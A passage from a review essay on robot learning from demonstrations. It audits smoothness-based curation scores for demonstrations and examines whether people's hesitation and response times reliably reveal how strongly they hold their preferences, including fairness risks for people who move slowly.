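All the human demonstrations in these comparisons succeeded. To test whether the scores could detect failure, Bassi used 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, of which 716 succeeded. Every attempt lasted exactly 150 steps, so length could not help identify the failures. Mandlekar and colleagues, who made the collection, trained a program by trial and error, saved copies of it along the way, and recorded 300 attempts by each copy, though Bassi describes the source as a scripted policy. Some of the failures therefore came from a program that had learned very little.

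Jerk had an AUROC of 0.706 for distinguishing successes from failures. Spectral arc length was close to chance at 0.454. TED scored 0.376, so a randomly chosen failure got a better TED score than a randomly chosen success about 62% of the time.

Bassi explains the inversion by comparing one success with one failure. In the successful attempt, the arm made a large movement down to the can and grasped it. For 84 of the 150 steps, it averaged 0.259 away from the smoothed path. In the failed attempt, the arm strayed from its smoothed path by a similar amount, 0.213, but only for the first 24 steps. It then hovered, opening and closing the gripper without placing the can, and averaged no more than 0.014 away from the smoothed path.

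TED averages these distances over the whole attempt. The large movement adds (84/150) × 0.259 = 0.145 to the successful attempt's score, while the approach adds (24/150) × 0.213 = 0.034 to the failed attempt's score. The final scores were 0.144 for the success and 0.042 for the failure, so the failure looked much smoother by this measure. Jerk gave the opposite result because the large movement was gradual and the hovering consisted of small, abrupt movements.

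TED's treatment of contact may have made this worse. A gripper that keeps opening and closing divides the recording into many short pieces, which a smooth curve fits easily.

This matters for hesitation, which Kulkarni and colleagues list among the faults that should make a movement less smooth. Suppose the quick run with the mug has 200 samples and the hand is an average of 1 centimetre from its smoothed path. Adding a 75-sample stop at a point where the hand's actual path meets the smoothed one lowers the average distance to 200/275, or 0.73 centimetres, which improves the score by 27%. A person who held the mug still while trying to choose a shelf could therefore get a better score than one who moved straight on.

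The hovering program's failures show that TED can reward a robot for getting stuck, and the formula treats a person's stillness the same way. They don't show how undecided people move, because the program had no choice to make.

### Training on the selected attempts

Bassi then used each score to select half of the 3,900 attempts and trained policies on them. These are the average success rates:

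| Training data | Policy without memory (10 runs) | Diffusion policy (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The 716 successes | 89.2% | 54.4% |
| No selection | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| Random half | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| Lowest jerk | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Best spectral arc length | 33.2% | – |
| Shortest path | 31.0% | – |
| Best TED | 24.0% | 9.2% |

Bassi lists the "no selection" data as 1,950 attempts too, so the table doesn't show what a policy would achieve with all 3,900.

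For the policy without memory, selecting demonstrations by TED gave a success rate a third lower than selecting a random half (p = 0.0001). All four scores had appeared harmful in an earlier analysis with five runs, but after five more runs, the results for jerk and spectral arc length were too close to those for the random half to show any harm.

TED also did worst with the diffusion policy, but the difference from a random half could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Selecting demonstrations by jerk nearly doubled the success rate.

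The results for jerk are odd, as a rough calculation shows. A random half would contain 358 of the 716 successes. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, then given the AUROCs, the half with the best TED scores would contain about 256 successes and the half with the lowest jerk about 527. The jerk selection would have nearly 50% more successes than the random one, yet the policy without memory gained nothing from the extra successes.

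Bassi doesn't know why the two policies differ. One possible cause is that the training data stored each action as a change in position. Chi and colleagues had found that this format suits simpler policies better than diffusion policy. More training would probably not have helped the diffusion policy, because its success rate had stopped improving.

How much it helps to select skilled operators' demonstrations depends on the kind of policy, even when a researcher knows exactly who those operators are. In tests by Mandlekar and colleagues on the can task, a policy without memory succeeded 83.3% of the time when it learned from the better operators and 56.7% when it learned from the worse ones. A policy with memory succeeded 99.3% and 92.0% of the time, so even perfect selection could have improved it only a little.

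### Defects added on purpose

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) added known defects to simulated demonstrations of moving an object to a goal. Subtle defects included shaky actions, tremor and recordings that ended early. In the structural defect, the gripper opened while carrying the object and dropped it. In each test, 40% of the demonstrations were defective, and every policy learned from 150 demonstrations.

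These are the results for seven scores:

| What the score measures | AUROC, subtle defects | AUROC, structural defect | Policy success, structural defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the actions are outliers | 0.968 | 0.543 | 35.3% |
| Similarity to the nearest other demonstrations | 0.871 | 0.863 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.625 | 0.500 | 38.7% |
| Agreement with the average movement | 0.528 | 0.762 | 37.3% |
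| Smoothness (spectral arc length) | 0.478 | 0.244 | 27.3% |
| A combination of action features | 0.002 | 0.291 | 32.0% |
| Variety of actions | 0.000 | 0.469 | 30.7% |

Without selection, the policy succeeded 36.0% of the time when the data contained the structural defect. With only clean demonstrations, it succeeded 62.7% of the time. Ranking by smoothness tended to place demonstrations in which the object was dropped above those in which it wasn't. The policy trained on demonstrations selected by smoothness did worst, but with only three training runs, the difference could be due to chance.

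Two scores detected the structural defect fairly well, but only selecting by similarity to the nearest demonstrations clearly improved the policy. Smoothness detected subtle defects no better than chance, yet selecting demonstrations by smoothness gave a success rate of 70.0%, compared with 55.3% without selection and 72.0% with clean data. These rates varied a lot between runs, so the improvement may not be reliable.

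Bedi argues that errors from shaky movements tend to cancel out during training because they go in different directions, while a gripper that always opens too early teaches the policy to drop things. By the same argument, many slightly shaky demonstrations of putting a mug on the right shelf might do less harm than smooth demonstrations of putting it on the wrong one.

### Unstable training results

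In a second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi used a more realistic simulator. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the robot dropped a bowl before reaching a plate. These failures ran for 500 steps, while the successes ended after about 325. Five of the seven scores separated failures from successes perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.000. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUROCs of those five scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

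Detection performance was again a poor guide to how well the trained policy worked. A score for when the gripper opened had the highest AUROC after the cut, 0.804, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Agreement with the average clean movement had an AUROC of 0.638, and its policy succeeded 90.0% of the time. The policy trained without selection succeeded 3.3% of the time. Bedi calls the gripper-timing policy the worst, but the paper's results show a lower success rate, 3.3%, for the outlier score's policy.

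This training test left little room for selection to improve the data. Each selection kept 60 demonstrations, but only 16 clean ones existed, so at least 44 of the 60 were defective. Even a perfect score could only reduce the defective share from 80% to 73%. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a rise in success from 3.3% to 90.0%, unless small differences in the data or the training run have very large effects. The successful score also needed clean demonstrations for comparison, which someone sorting an unlabelled collection would not have.

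Bedi's third audit, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), provides direct evidence of this instability. In five runs on one task, the same selection method gave success rates of 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100%.

This audit also divided each demonstration into phases, such as approaching and lifting, and used the most suitable score for each one. This gave a lower average success rate on all three tasks than using one score for every phase. Bedi suggests that the defect affected only the lift, so averaging across four phases gave the evidence of it a quarter of the weight. Averaging could also hide a demonstrator's doubt at the fork between two shelves if the rest of the run was fluent.

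Bedi also concludes that the best choice of scores does not transfer between tasks, because no phase had the same best score on any two tasks. But the paper's list of chosen scores shows that each phase had the same best score on two of the three tasks.

### What RINSE's results still support

Kulkarni and colleagues intend RINSE for collections without failures, so the tests on failed attempts go beyond what they claim for it. Their best evidence comes from successful demonstrations. Among 100 nut demonstrations by experienced operators, a policy trained on the 50 with the best TED scores succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 47% for a policy trained on the other 50. In the block-pushing task, TED also beat random selection when they kept 50 or 150 demonstrations instead of 100.

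Demonstration length is unlikely to explain TED's gains, because Bassi found a correlation of only 0.14 between TED and length on the can task. Length could explain much more of the benefit of selecting by spectral arc length. Short demonstrations may be easier to learn from, in which case a researcher could get the same improvement by keeping the shortest ones. Neither Kulkarni and colleagues nor Bassi trained a policy on the shortest demonstrations for comparison. Sojib and colleagues didn't either, although their score, total spectral power, also tends to rise with length.

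Bassi's results for TED depend on a version of the program rebuilt from the RINSE paper, and this version may differ from the original. The tests on failures cover only one task. Bassi says robomimic has no other task with failures, but Mandlekar and colleagues also collected machine-generated attempts at lifting a cube, which could provide a second test. Bassi's audit and Bedi's three are single-author preprints, and Bassi is an independent researcher, so replication by other groups is important.

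The most secure finding is that RINSE's version of spectral arc length mostly measures duration. This follows from the formula, and it appeared on both tasks that Bassi tested. The gap between detection and benefit is also well supported, since two authors found it using different scores, simulators and policies, although the training results are too unstable to rank the scores. The harm from TED is clear only for one kind of policy learning from one program's attempts at one task, and jerk's success with diffusion policy is just as narrow.

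None of these studies recorded whether a demonstrator was in doubt. A researcher could test whether doubt makes a demonstration less useful by asking people how sure they were after each successful run, matching sure and unsure runs by length, and training a policy on each group. If the two policies did equally well, there would be no reason to discard a demonstration because the person had hesitated.

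## From slow movement to weak values: the argument and its risks

A robot designer who wants to know what people care about could reason from a slow demonstration to a weak preference in four steps:

1. The person slowed down because they were deciding something.
2. They were deciding what they valued, not what was true or feasible.
3. A longer decision means a smaller difference in value between the options.
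4. A small difference means that the person cares little, so the robot may choose for them.

The conclusion is convenient because it lets the robot use whichever option is easier. But the argument has four steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is about 41%.

### What the person was deciding

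Narrow gaps, awkward controls and habit also slow people down. The first step, inferring uncertainty from slow movement, is therefore safest when someone stops exactly where the routes to two shelves split, the controls are responding, and the same person doesn't stop there when the cupboard has only one shelf.

Even then, the person may be trying to remember where mugs go, which is a question of fact. The length of the pause doesn't rule this out. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, cite a large literature showing that response time depends on how easily people can tell the options apart, in memory and perception as well as choices about money. The best defence of the second step is to remove the other questions in advance. If the demonstrator knows the kitchen and has already tested the brackets,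 a pause at the fork is more likely to be about what they want.

### Slow decisions and close options

The third step has good evidence, some of the best from Krajbich and colleagues, although their paper is a warning about response times. They analysed 70 choices by each of 25 people who divided money between themselves and a stranger. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds on average and generous ones 3.10, which might suggest that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes deliberation.

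But participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so more of the selfish choices were easy. The researchers estimated how much each person valued the stranger's money, then compared choices with equal differences in value between the options. The gap in speed between selfish and generous choices disappeared, but choices between options of similar value were still slower.

Krajbich and colleagues use the term "reverse inference" for the mistake of concluding that a process produced a response because the response was fast and the process tends to be fast. They illustrate the problem with an experimenter who wants to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. Ale choices will be quick if the experimenter picks excellent ales and poor bourbons, and bourbon choices will be quick if the ales are poor and the bourbons excellent.

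They then changed the options in a real experiment to make the pattern reverse. Each of 175 people had 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a shared pot for a group of four. Every unit in the pot paid each member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units. An earlier study by Rand, Greene and Nowak had used 0.5, found that quicker people gave more, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. These are the shares of their money that people gave in the new experiment:

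| Payment to each member per unit | Average | Faster half of participants | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The difference in the middle row could be chance (p = 0.12). In the other two rows, the faster people favoured whichever option was more attractive overall. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) later reached a compatible conclusion in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*. They found that people who gave intermediate amounts took longer than those at either extreme, and attributed slow responses to conflict between the options.

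A robot designer could make the same mistake as the ale experimenter. Many people will hesitate before taking a safe route past a vase if it takes ten seconds longer than the direct one, but they will hardly hesitate if it takes one second longer. Their concern for the vase may be the same in both cases, so their hesitation depends as much on the length of the detour as on how much they care about the vase.

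Response time depends on more than the difference in value between the options. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets and found that people chose faster when the two options were worth more in total. Even when the options were equally good, an increase of one standard deviation in total value shortened response times by about 4%. The effect was absent when the options were numbers or numerical gambles.

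The relative size of the two effects varies between studies. Total value affected response times about as much as the difference in value did in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, but the difference had the larger effect in *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know*. A slow choice may therefore mean that the options are close in value, that neither is very attractive, or both.

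*Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can reveal which option someone prefers, even without assumptions about how people's choices vary, but only with enough data to estimate the full distribution of times for each choice. Means and medians aren't enough, and a single demonstration is too little data to estimate even those.

### Preference strength and stakes

If the first three steps are right and the person really values the options almost equally, a robot that picks the slightly worse one leaves them only slightly worse off. This is the best defence of letting the robot choose, and it is a good one when the choice is between two brands of salt.

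Now suppose a flood is rising, and the robot can save only one of two heirlooms, a grandmother's ring or a grandfather's watch. Let the values be:

| Choice | Better option | Other option | Difference | Loss if the robot drops the one it carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | About 2 |
| Heirlooms | 200.0 | 199.9 | 0.1 | About 200 |

The preference strength is 0.1 in both rows, so the noisy-choice model predicts the same choice probabilities. The stakes, meaning what the person stands to gain or lose overall, are a hundred times higher for the heirlooms. If hurrying adds a 5% chance of dropping the object, the expected loss is 0.1 for the salt and 10 for the heirloom. A robot that inferred only that the owner "cares little" might hurry in both cases.

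A person who cares little which of two items is chosen does not necessarily care little about the items themselves. Even the narrower claim, that they care little which, is riskier with heirlooms than with salt, because the robot has to estimate the difference in value between the items. A 5% error in the value of one item is 0.1 for salt worth 2 but 10 for an heirloom worth 200, and an error of 10 could hide a strong preference. The owner may also want to make the choice personally, and would lose something if the robot made it, even if it chose the heirloom they would have chosen.

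Pirrone and colleagues' finding gives the fourth step some support, since a slow choice between equally good options is slight evidence that neither is worth much. But the finding comes from laboratory choices about things like snacks and small sums of money. Someone who might lose an heirloom has good reason to demand more evidence before deciding, which would make them slower.

In other cases slowness is a direct sign of high value. Imagine a person setting down a treasured vase in the only place it fits, with nothing to choose. Let the chance of breaking it be 0.05/T if the placement takes T seconds, let each second cost 0.25, and let V be the vase's value. The expected cost is then

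0.05V/T + 0.25T

This is lowest when T = √(0.2V). A cheap vase worth 20 takes 2 seconds, and a treasured one worth 180 takes 6. A robot that treated slow movement as a sign of weak values would conclude that the cheap vase mattered more.

### Noise or indifference

Because choices alone can't separate β from the size of a preference, the same behaviour can fit opposite accounts of what matters to a person. Suppose someone often hesitates and puts the mug on the upper shelf 73.1% of the time. These two descriptions fit equally well:

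| What the hesitation means | β | Difference in reward | Chance of the upper shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference: a reliable chooser with a weak preference | 2 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Noise: an unreliable chooser with a strong preference | 0.5 | 2 | 0.731 |

In both rows, β times the difference is 1, but the robot should act differently depending on which description is correct. Suppose the robot has learned from the person's other choices that using the lower shelf would save them effort worth 1. The robot should switch to the lower shelf if the preference for the upper one is worth 0.5, but keep using the upper shelf if that preference is worth 2.

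Timing may not settle the question either. If both people have the same threshold in the drift-diffusion model, but the second perceives differences in value a quarter as clearly as the first, the evidence builds up at the same rate for both, because clarity times the difference in value is the same (1 × 0.5 = 0.25 × 2). They therefore make the same choices and take the same time. The second person could be a novice who cares a great deal about the result but can't yet see how each shelf affects it.

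Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number doesn't change which options it ranks higher. A robot that uses one wrong β for everything can therefore still rank the options correctly. But if it uses a different β for hesitant choices than for fluent ones, it rescales the shelf preference without rescaling the value of effort, which can reverse their order.

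Their main result is more general. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. For someone who stops and then uses the upper shelf, the possibilities include:

- They value nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
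- They value exactly what they did, including the stop, and carry it out perfectly.
- They hate exactly what they did, and their planner always picks the worst action.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. The absurd explanations are short because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases, such as when they forget things and how much irrelevant numbers sway them. Reversing the signs of a realistic reward and its planner attributes the opposite values to the person and adds almost no length to the program.

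Adding timing to the recording gives us more behaviour to explain, but we can invent a planner to explain that too. The solution is to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One example is that people who stop to think are trying to choose well. The designer can't infer this assumption from the recording, so they have to choose and defend it.

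### Judging character by speed

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. One of these seems to be that a quick decision shows clear motives. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One man decided quickly and the other after long deliberation. Participants thought the quick man had the worse character when both kept the money, and the better character when both handed the wallet in.

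In a second experiment, 553 students read about a poor mother whose wealthy employer offered to triple her salary if he could adopt her son. She had reason to suspect his intentions, and answered after either 3 seconds or 3 days. Students judged her more harshly for accepting quickly than for accepting slowly. They also tended to think better of her for refusing quickly, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The results fit the idea that people take a quick answer as a sign of certainty, and certainty as a sign that one motive was much stronger than the other.

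By contrast, an earlier study by Tetlock and colleagues found that participants thought worse of a hospital director the longer he took to decide whether to pay for a child's operation, even if he eventually refused. When Critcher and colleagues repeated the refusal case with 181 students, the students wanted to punish the director more when he refused quickly (an average of 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 9) than when he refused slowly (3.39). A quick refusal also looked worse in a second version with different questions.

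These experiments show how observers interpret speed, but the characters were fictional, so the experiments couldn't test whether observers judged real motives correctly. Critcher and colleagues warn that a person may decide quickly because they don't understand the decision, or do the right thing quickly because the alternative never tempted them. A person may also be slow because the moral implications aren't yet clear to them. People who have thought about an issue for years may be unfairly suspicious of someone who is considering it for the first time.

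The researchers compare a slow decision to a long tug-of-war, which suggests that the two sides are equally strong. The comparison also shows why closely matched options don't imply low stakes, since two very strong teams can pull for as long as two weak ones. A robot that learned from observers' judgements could learn to recognise balanced motives without learning how strong they were.

### The best case for using response times

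The strongest argument for using response times comes from Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They study the kind of data that developers use to train language models, in which many anonymous people each pick the better of two options. They prove that response times make it possible to find the group's average strength of preference in cases where choices alone do not.

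Suppose everyone in a shared building has a decision threshold of 1. 80% mildly prefer the upper shelf, with a drift of 0.5, and 20% strongly prefer the lower one, with a drift of −3. The average drift is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so the lower shelf is better for the group, but people will choose the upper shelf 58.5% of the time. A building in which everyone slightly prefers the upper shelf, with a drift of 0.17, would produce the same 58.5%. If each person chooses only once, an observer could not use their choices to tell the two buildings apart, no matter how many choices were recorded.

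Response times could distinguish the two cases. Where everyone has the same mild preference, choosing either shelf takes 0.99 seconds on average. In the divided building, choosing the upper shelf takes an average of 0.92 seconds and choosing the lower one takes 0.64, because the people with the strong preference answer quickly.

The method codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. If the threshold is 1, the formula gives these weights:

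| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 3.0 |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 |
| 1 s | 0.16 |
| 2 s | 0.004 |

Echenique and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the average equals the group's true average drift, whatever mixture of preferences the group contains. They also show how to estimate the threshold from the frequency of very fast answers in the same data, since such answers are rare when the threshold is high. In tests on simulated data and on real choices about waiting for money, the method did as well as a version that was given the threshold. A method that used only choices stopped improving with more data because its bias remained.

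*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* makes a similar argument about adapting to new people and offers further evidence from 42 people's real choices between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices from an unfamiliar group, a program predicted the group's other choices correctly 63.1% of the time without response times and 70.5% with them.

Echenique and colleagues' main proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. They compare this to assuming that everyone has the same β, which is the quantity in dispute when someone hesitates. A more cautious person might have a threshold of 2 and a drift of 1. Over many answers, the weights in the table would give this person an average contribution of about 0.14, when it should be 1. They would count about a seventh as much as someone with the same preference who decides less cautiously.

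If thresholds vary, estimating a single one from the fastest answers makes this worse, because the least cautious people give most of those answers. With enough data, the estimate approaches their threshold. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for unequal thresholds and for time spent on things other than deciding, and robot demonstrations would need both.

### Discounting slow people

The clearest risk is that a robot will give less weight to people who move or decide slowly for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Suppose 80 people in a building prefer the upper shelf by 1 unit each. Another 20 use wheelchairs, can't reach the upper shelf, and prefer the lower one by 5 units each. The average preference for the upper shelf is (80 × 1 − 20 × 5) / 100 = −0.2, so the robot should use the lower shelf.

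Now suppose the robot divides by response time to estimate preference strength, and the wheelchair users take twice as long because its controls are hard for them to reach. Their preference of 5 looks like 2.5, and the average becomes (80 − 50) / 100 = +0.3, so the robot starts putting everyone's mugs on the upper shelf. An older person who moves carefully or a novice still learning the joystick would lose influence in the same way.

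People's decision-making habits may also affect how quickly they respond. In *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, people who scored higher on cognitive instability, an aspect of impulsivity, answered moral dilemmas more slowly when they had no time limit. The group without a limit had only 28 people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

One remedy is to subtract each person's time on a task with nothing to decide. This requires an extra session and creates a record of each person's movement speed, which could reveal a disability they would rather not disclose. It also doesn't correct for differences in caution, because such a task doesn't measure the decision threshold.

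Another remedy is to compare each person's times only with their own, as *ResponseRank* does, but then the robot can no longer compare how strong preferences are between people. It could learn that a wheelchair user cares more about the shelf than about which mug they get, but not that they care five times as much about the shelf as their neighbours do. If it then gave everyone's shelf preference equal strength, the upper shelf would win by 80 to 20. To protect the people with most at stake, the robot's designer would have to learn about their needs in some other way, such as by asking them.

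### Rewarding quick mistakes

A robot that treats speed as a sign of conviction will also learn more from people who are confidently wrong. Someone who believes crystal glasses are dishwasher-safe will load them without a pause, while someone who knows they can crack may stop to check each one. If the robot gives more weight to quick demonstrations, it learns to load the crystal.

The remedy is to check whether a demonstration was right before considering how fast it was. For the glasses, a person who knows about crystal could review the recordings, though this would take a lot of time with thousands of demonstrations. A larger problem is that some choices have no right answer to check against. No expert can say which heirloom the owner ought to prefer, so the check can catch mistakes of fact but can't be applied to the preferences the robot was trying to learn.

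### Changing pace to be counted

People may also change their pace once they know that speed affects the robot's estimate. If the robot divides by response time, a person who answers in half a second instead of one second doubles the apparent strength of their preference. Some people could hurry to get their way, and others might slow down to look thoughtful.

Hurrying could also change what people choose, but the evidence is mixed, so this is a less certain problem than the distortion of timing. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which those under time pressure chose equal outcomes more often, and efficient ones less often, than those who had to wait before answering. But time pressure had no effect on a simpler choice about sharing money. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, experiments with over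 1,400 people in three countries found no effect of time pressure on moral judgements or charitable giving.

Designers could prevent gaming by not telling people that the robot uses their timing. But people can't consent to an inference they don't know about, and once they found out, they would have good reason to distrust the robot.

A more open remedy is to use timing only to decide when to ask a question, never to decide how much a person's preference counts. People who hurried would then gain only fewer questions, and slow demonstrators could explain themselves instead of losing influence. This gives up most of the information about preference strength that Echenique and colleagues hope to recover. It also means more interruptions, and unless the robot adjusts for each person's usual pace, it will mostly interrupt people who are slow for reasons other than doubt.
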